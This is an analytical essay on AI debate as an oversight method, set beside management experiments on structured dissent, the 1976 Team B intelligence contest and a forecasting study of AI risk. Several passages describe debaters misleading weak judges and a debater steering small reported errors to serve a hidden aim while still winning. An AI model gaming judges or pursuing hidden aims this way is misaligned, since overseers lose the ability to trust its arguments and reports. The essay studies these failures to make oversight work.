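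In the same post, the team suggests training small models with a small judge, then using a more powerful judge that took no part in the training as a stand-in for the truth. This would catch some failures, because Alice would have had no practice at pleasing the stronger judge. A trick that worked only on the weaker judge would raise only the weaker judge's score. If the two judges' scores diverged, the researchers would have good reason to stop.

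Researchers would learn much less if the scores rose together, because two models that learned from similar text may both overrate ornate prose. A researcher can show that one model is better at mathematics by counting its right answers, but no such count can show that it is a better judge of fiction. Larger models are not reliably good at related tasks either, as Baig and colleagues found with research proposals.

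A stand-in judge should therefore come from a different developer and should first be shown to agree with human critics on held-out stories. The critics should read stories from late in the training as well as early ones, because a judge that agrees with them about ordinary stories may still be wrong about stories produced after weeks of optimisation.

### Objections that the judge checks

A debater's skill also matters less when the judge checks objections instead of accepting them because a capable critic made them. A false objection should then fail, however well the critic wrote it.

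Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* counts how often judges did their own checking in the authors' May 2026 experiments on code and logic puzzles. In each pairing, the critic was a stronger model than the judge.

| Critic and judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
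| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

In the last two pairings, the judge checked less when a critic was present. These figures cover only the judge's correct verdicts, so we can't tell from them how often the judge checked before reaching a wrong one. With only five pairings, it is also hard to separate the habit of checking from general ability.

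In one example, a good objection helped the judge find an error in a program. The program had to build a tree, a set of branching points, with a given total for the sizes of all its branches. It rejected totals smaller than the number of points, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is higher than the number of points. The judge worked through a case with three points, found that the total had to be at least five, and saw that the program would wrongly accept three. Without the critic, the judge had tested only a trivial case and the examples supplied with the problem, and had accepted the program.

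In another example, the judge only appeared to check the critic's objection. The critic had correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly wrote in it that the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, without making them reject many more right ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first speech. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the verdict stayed the same in at least 94% of cases.

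Later speeches may be more useful when the critic is less honest. The critic in these experiments wasn't trained to win and could agree with the solution. Bob was trained to win, and when the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge, it judged better if Alice could reply to him. She could use her replies to expose Bob's bluffs, although she also learned to write in capitals and make accusations against him.

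Even without knowing whether a novel is good, an experimenter could test whether the judge of a debate about it checks the critic's objections. The critic could include a few plainly false ones, such as that the narrator's sister disappears after chapter 9, when she has a long scene in chapter 12. A judge who accepts many of these is relying on the critic. The test would not help with the objection that the slow chapters are lifeless, which the judge can check only by rereading them. Elasky and colleagues say they do not know whether their results carry over to such questions.

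### True evidence that misleads

Even a judge who checks every claim can be misled, because debaters choose which true claims to make. With the extra rent included, the appliance maker's plan gains £13 million on average but has a two-in-five chance of losing £35 million. A board that heard only about the average gain would think much better of the plan than a board that heard only about the chance of loss.

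*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses mathematically how a debater can pursue a hidden aim alongside its task, such as winning. If many different arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that also serves the hidden aim.

In one example, a debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge rejects it if the error exceeds a set tolerance. The debater can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction and still win. The judge can learn something from the pattern of shifts about a separate question that the debate was not meant to address. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

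The verdict in this example stays correct, so Holland and colleagues have not shown that true evidence leads judges to wrong verdicts. But their point about small errors does apply to business plans. If a sales forecast multiplies ten estimates and each is 3% too high, the forecast is 34% too high, even though no single estimate seems worth challenging. Holland and colleagues propose checking whether errors persist in one direction over several rounds. A board could similarly check whether all the rounding in a plan favours the plan.

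Debaters can be more selective about what they mention when the subject is a novel, because there is no correct verdict to check their arguments against. The opponent can supply what the first debater left out, which is a clear advantage over consultancy, where only one model argues. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same things. If the model pays no attention to how a book sounds when read aloud, neither debater is likely to mention it.

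### Rating arguments apart from their effect

Judges can also rate how good each argument is instead of deciding who won. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to questions that have no answer key, mostly in philosophy, AI safety and politics. It contains 951 critiques of short texts, each rated from 0 to 1 on several scales.

The two most important scales are centrality and strength. Centrality measures how badly the text's position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes.

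The scoring rules give no credit for much of what makes arguments persuasive. A critique is not rated stronger for sounding confident or appealing to authority, so Bob's capitals would not have helped him. Any text that adds nothing to the argument counts as "dead weight".

Raters often found it hard to tell centrality from strength. One critique was that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think tactically. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the raters roughly agreed on how much damage the critique did, but disagreed on how far centrality or strength limited it. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare scores.

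On 209 critiques, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.14 on a measure that combines the scales. Ratings from GPT-5, the best AI model tested, differed from Cooper's by 0.21. In another test, four to six people rated 52 critiques and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about their disagreements. Only three large disagreements remained afterward. But no second group rated the same critiques, so it is hard to know how much of this agreement was specific to that group.

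The most encouraging result is that raters could agree closely on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. A debate judge would need to assess the two separately in the same way.

They did worse when a critique relied on intuition. One such critique addressed a text's claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. It compared a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government had removed at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The critique's overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Objections to a novel usually depend on a reader's response in a similar way.

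The scales work better for objections to plans than for objections to novels. The objection about the missing leases has a strength close to 1, because the documents prove the cost. Its centrality depends on whether the firm could survive the larger loss, which the board can find out. Two critics who agree that the family novel's middle is slow may still disagree about how central that objection is, and they can't use the scale to settle it.

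To test for the effects of presentation, a third model could rewrite both cases in plain prose after a debate, keeping every point, and the same judge could read the new versions with no memory of the old ones. If the verdict changes, and the change persists over several runs, presentation probably decided the original debate. This test needs no answer key. It should work better for plans than for novels, because a critic's choice of words sometimes makes a reader notice something in a book, and a plain rewriting could lose that effect.

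## Adversarial argument about strategic plans

Managers used organised opposition to test their plans long before anyone proposed it for AI systems. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan, while in dialectical inquiry, someone presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of such methods in the fifty years after Richard Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry.

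### Attack and counterplan

Suppose four managers at the appliance maker have to decide whether to close the shops. Under devil's advocacy, they might proceed like this.

1. Ruth and Omar write down the plan, along with the facts and assumptions behind it. One assumption is that most customers who now visit a shop will buy online instead.
2. Priya and Leo look for everything wrong with it. They point out that several leases run for two more years and that people like to open an oven's door before buying. They offer no plan of their own.
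3. Ruth and Omar revise the plan. They might keep the shops with unexpired leases open as showrooms, since the firm owes the rent anyway.
4. Priya and Leo attack the new version, and the pairs continue until all four accept a plan.

Dialectical inquiry begins with the same written plan but continues differently.

1. Priya and Leo take each important assumption and state its opposite, for example that customers who cannot see an oven will go to a rival.
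2. They design the best plan they can on those opposite assumptions, such as keeping every shop and competing on service.
3. The two pairs argue about which assumptions are true.
4. All four write a plan based on the assumptions that survive, and it may resemble neither of the first two.

Devil's advocacy can leave a group with a plan that everyone doubts and no alternative. Dialectical inquiry supplies an alternative based on opposite assumptions, but the opposite of a false assumption can also be false. For example, if customers will buy toasters online but not ovens, then a plan that assumes they will buy appliances online and a counterplan that assumes they won't are both mistaken.

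Researchers usually compare these methods with one of two others. In the consensus approach, a group discusses the problem freely until everyone can accept a decision. In the expert approach, the group receives one recommended plan and nobody challenges it.

### What the experiments found

Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, asked people to propose strategies for a company described in a written case. Some had no help, and the others received expert advice, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry, in writing or on videotape. People who read the devil's advocate's critique thought of more strategies than those who read a counterplan or unchallenged advice, and an expert's report influenced their final recommendations less. But they thought of fewer ideas for particular departments, such as marketing, than people who had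 no help. Schwenk counted ideas here, so these results do not show whether the ideas were good.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students recommend a strategy. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions higher when groups used either of two adversarial methods, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, than when they used consensus. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

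*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same pattern among fast-advancing middle managers. Groups using the adversarial methods made better decisions, and their members reported rethinking more of their own assumptions but accepted the decisions less. Practice improved the decisions and people's reactions to the process, and made the groups faster.

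Lower acceptance can be expensive, because managers have to carry out the plan they choose. The appliance maker stands to gain £45 million or lose £35 million, so each percentage point drop in the chance of success costs it £0.8 million on average. If half-hearted managers lower that chance by five points, the firm loses £4 million on average, which could outweigh the benefit of a somewhat better plan.

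*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and expert advice in groups that met face to face and groups that communicated by computer. Devil's advocacy led groups to consider more solutions and choose a better one than the other two methods did. The computer groups considered more solutions than the face-to-face groups and were happier with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

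The results of these experiments and two others conflict on which adversarial method is better. Of the two others, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* gave 25 groups a complex planning task. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) had business students and experienced managers run companies in a simulation called the Executive Game.

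| Experiment | Devil's advocacy compared with dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|
| Schwenk, 1984 | More strategies, when people read the material |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986 | Similar recommendations, worse assumptions |
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1989 | No difference |
| *The Boundaries Extended*, 1991 | Worse long-term planning, less satisfaction |
| Valacich and Schwenk, 1995 | More solutions, better recommendation |
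| Stone and colleagues | Better assumptions, but slower |

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy beat unchallenged expert advice, and found weaker evidence that dialectical inquiry did. Fjermestad likewise finds that experiments favour devil's advocacy, but that case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. The organisations may have benefited from something the experiments lacked, such as managers who knew the business and had to live with the decision. But a case study rarely shows what the same firm would have decided without the method, so the experiments are better evidence that a method caused an improvement.

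### Whether "better" was only an opinion

A high rating from judges does not show that a company following the strategy would have prospered. The judges may only be rewarding thoroughness. A group that has spent an hour attacking its assumptions will probably write a document with more caveats and clearer reasons, even if its recommendation stays the same. In the 1986 experiment, judges also rated the assumptions, which the adversarial methods explicitly tell people to examine.

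Disagreement among judges is a smaller problem. If their ratings were mostly noise, they would be unlikely to favour the adversarial groups consistently across experiments. But a taste shared by the judges could also produce that pattern.

A stronger reply comes from experiments in which one option really was the best. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave each group member a different clue, so the group could identify the best option only by pooling their clues. Groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which the researchers warn could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. Based on similar experiments, the researchers expect the benefit to be smaller when the clues are harder to put together.

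The result shows that attacking a proposal can help people use information they already have. If Omar knows about the leases and Leo knows why customers return ovens, an attack on the plan may prompt them to share what they know. The result is much weaker evidence that an attack helps when nobody knows how rivals will respond.

Some early experiments also used tasks with correct answers. People predicted a number from several loosely related clues, and the experimenters measured the error. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) described the results as inconclusive and said they may have depended on the order in which people received the material. They doubted that these studies had tested the two methods properly, and predicting a number is very different from planning a company's future.

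Business simulations come closer to real strategy because the simulated company responds to its managers' decisions. *The Boundaries Extended* found that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and that participants were more satisfied with it, unlike in the earlier experiments. But a simulation's designers decide in advance which strategies will succeed, so a team can do well by working out what the designers believed about business.

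### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that a devil's advocate's objections are less useful because the advocate may not believe them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high one. The researchers had written all of this person's arguments in advance and used the same ones whether the dissenter was presented as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

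Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly prompted thoughts defending the opinion participants already held. Since the arguments were identical, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and whether that opinion matched the assigned one. They also looked at the number and quality of solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who really believed the assigned position. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that a real opponent stimulates people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone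 who is pretending. She adds that challenging a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

These findings are compatible with the management experiments, because assigned dissent can be worse than sincere dissent and still better than none. A firm can look for a manager who sincerely disagrees with the plan. If every manager likes it, a devil's advocate may be the best option available.

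Sincere debaters can't swap sides to cancel out a difference in skill, because an opponent of the plan stops being sincere when he has to defend it. A board that wants to hear real conviction must therefore find another way to keep the better speaker's skill from deciding the verdict.

### Team B

The US government arranged a contest between sincere opponents in 1976. Every year its intelligence agencies wrote the president a joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these forecasts had been too low. In 1975 it proposed that outsiders examine the same secret evidence to see whether it supported a different conclusion. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put the idea off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

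The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes the procedure.

1. Analysts from the CIA and the other agencies, known as Team A, drafted the 1976 estimate as usual.
2. Three outside groups, together called Team B, studied the same data. Two took technical questions and one took Soviet aims.
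3. The two sides worked mostly apart until Team B had written its first drafts.
4. They then met formally three times to argue.

The agencies published their estimate and Team B wrote its own reports, but no judge chose a winner, whereas an AI debate ends with a judge's decision.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group on Soviet aims. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists several generals and Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, among the group's members. It also records that Pipes hoped to recruit the veteran official Paul Nitze, who did join. The group believed that the agencies had misread the Soviet Union by assuming that it thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did, and that it was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives*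 (2025), a sympathetic reprint of extracts from Team B's report, also mentions the agencies' habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

### Who won the argument

The Senate committee found that the technical discussions went well, with concessions on both sides and useful criticism from Team B. The discussion of Soviet aims was less productive, and the committee thought its outcome was predetermined because everyone on that panel came from one part of the range of expert opinion. The agencies had also sent "relatively junior specialists" to argue against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Such a gap in skill can decide a debate regardless of its merits, and neither side could make up for it by switching positions.

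Team B also departed from its sponsors' request for alternative estimates for 1976, which would have been close to dialectical inquiry. Its panel on Soviet aims instead spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, which is closer to devil's advocacy. A reader could learn that the agencies had made mistakes, but would have had less to compare with the agencies' current forecast.

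Accounts differ on how far the more forceful side prevailed. A newspaper reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", but the committee said this was incorrect. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise had intimidated analysts with more balanced views and was really a political effort to make the estimate gloomier. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who defended Team B, said its opinion had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. Hart and Moynihan could both be right, since a group can persuade official Washington without showing that the evidence supports its view.

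Later evidence counted against Team B's weapons forecasts. POGO's *It's Time to Bench Team B* (2004), an article by the former Pentagon official Lawrence Korb, calls Team B's report "grossly inaccurate". Team B predicted that by 1984 the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers able to reach the United States, but the Soviets had deployed 235. Team B also claimed that the Soviets were working on a submarine that would be very hard to detect, although it had found no evidence of one. An internal CIA review in 1989 concluded that even the official estimates of the previous decade had exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

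Defenders reply that Team B was right to challenge the agencies, and the record of the 1960s supports them. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff reports that the 1964 estimate expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 long-range missiles by mid-1970, when it had 1,371. He traces the low forecasts of these years partly to an assumption that the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack. Someone told to argue from the opposite assumption might have exposed the mistake.

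But the agencies' record does not show that Team B's alternative was right. The agencies had also badly overestimated Soviet strength. In 1957 they thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, and it had four. Their record shows that forecasts of this kind are unreliable, and Team B's were no exception. Garthoff remarked, in a passage quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*, that the panel's more ominous findings were not surprising given its ominous assumptions.

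The argument over Soviet aims is harder to settle than the argument over bombers. The encyclopedia entry *Team B* quotes a later defender who admits the panel made mistakes but says Russian sources prove it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues", which concern Soviet nuclear strategy. Even if Soviet generals planned to win a nuclear war, that would not show that their government wanted one, because most armies plan to win the wars they might have to fight.

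Moynihan also defended the choice of members, because he thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the earlier estimates if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. This is a good defence of Team B as a critic, but it does little to justify treating the team's conclusions as a balanced estimate, as some readers evidently did.

Senator Malcolm Wallop objected more generally that the committee could not judge the quality of the opposing arguments, because it had examined the procedure without asking who was right about the Soviet Union. He was right that a fair procedure can produce a wrong answer. But a government has to decide how much to trust an argument years before anyone can count the bombers, and it can see flaws in the procedure immediately, such as one side sending junior staff.

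### Two months of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to avoid a contest like Team B's by using a method called adversarial collaboration. It asked opponents to work together, describe each other's views fairly, and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The institute had already tried to get experts on particular risks and skilled general forecasters to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion in 2022, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on AI or had not understood each other.

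Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Most of the concerned group were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

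They then argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023, mostly on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. Moderators joined most calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
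|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates, and whether they became more or less worried depends on which average one uses. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. There was no comparison group that followed the news without arguing, so we can't tell how much the discussion contributed.

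Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. The study also gave the sceptics ample opportunity to be persuaded. They read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most attended question sessions with experts on the risk.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Although their estimates differed, the groups had similar views on other questions. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%.

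Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements about how events would unfold:

- how soon AI would far surpass people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

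The groups disagreed on these points because they reason differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Two researchers in TASTE had a similar dispute over how much weight to give novelty. In both disputes, each side can understand the other's reason and still give it little weight.

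Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the answer were yes, and the concerned group would worry less if it were no. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

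Scientists who collaborate with their opponents sometimes change their minds. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Such scientists usually have new experimental results to discuss by the end of the collaboration, whereas the people arguing about AI risk had only forecasts.

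The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

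This is evidence against the sceptics' expectation of slow change. It is weaker evidence against the rest of their case, because they already expected very capable AI this century and mainly doubted that it would kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters overall were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than the others.

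### What a plan has that a novel lacks

Most plans contain assumptions that someone can check in advance, as the appliance maker can check its leases. Plans also have results, though these can come late and depend on luck. Team B's bomber forecast took eight years to fail, and the argument about Soviet aims continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Once people know the result, outcome bias will also affect their opinion of the decision.

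Another problem is that predictions about a plan can change what happens, whereas criticism can change a novel's reputation but not its text. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when they depended partly on what the United States did. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of AI risk because other people had begun to respond to it. If a warning leads a firm to fix its plan, the predicted failure may never happen, and the person who gave the warning will look wrong.

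Still, a firm can often run an early test, and its advisers may then agree on what to do even if they never agree on the odds. Suppose the appliance maker closes its shops in one region for six months. Before the trial, an adviser who supports the plan and one who opposes it each write down how they would respond to the result.

| | Chance that the trial goes well | Chance the plan succeeds after a good trial | Chance after a bad trial | Chance before the trial |
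|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 70% | 72% | 32% | 60% |
| Opponent | 40% | 64% | 24% | 40% |

The plan makes money on average if its chance of success is above about 44%. Before the trial, the supporter would go ahead and the opponent would not. After it, both would go ahead if the result was good and stop if it was bad. Their estimates would still differ by eight percentage points, but the board would not have to decide who was right. No comparable trial could settle whether the family novel is good, since testing it on a hundred readers would show only how many enjoyed it.

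### Improving a plan and choosing between plans

Most of the management experiments tested whether criticism led a group to a better plan. A judge in an AI debate instead has to choose between two sides as they stand, and an argument that helps with one of these tasks can hinder the other.

With the extra rent included, closing the shops gains the firm £13 million on average. Suppose the rival plan of keeping the shops and competing on service would gain £15 million. A judge choosing between them should choose the rival plan. But suppose the criticism about the leases leads Ruth and Omar to use those shops as showrooms, which earns back £3 million whether or not the plan succeeds. Their plan now gains £16 million on average, so it is the better one.

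That ranking could also change, because nobody has attacked the rival plan. If the same treatment raised it to £18 million, it would be ahead again. A board choosing between plans should therefore let each side revise its proposal after criticism, then compare the revised versions. It should also ask both sides for the same amount of detail, because an opponent can find far more to attack in a plan that lists its leases, prices and sales forecasts than in a promise to "compete on service".

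Criticism can improve a plan even when the critic is biased. Priya may dislike online shopping and exaggerate every other objection, but the firm still benefits from learning about the leases. Her bias does more harm if the board treats her overall opinion as a forecast, as Team B's bias did when readers treated its critique as an estimate. Accelerators that choose start-ups partly by how warmly the founders present have a similar problem, because they are using the pitches to select companies rather than helping applicants improve them.

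Editors also criticise books to improve them, but with a novel it is harder to separate improvement from judgment. Anyone who wants the appliance maker to earn money can see that using the empty shops is an improvement, whereas the two editors disagree about whether the family novel would be better without its slow chapters.
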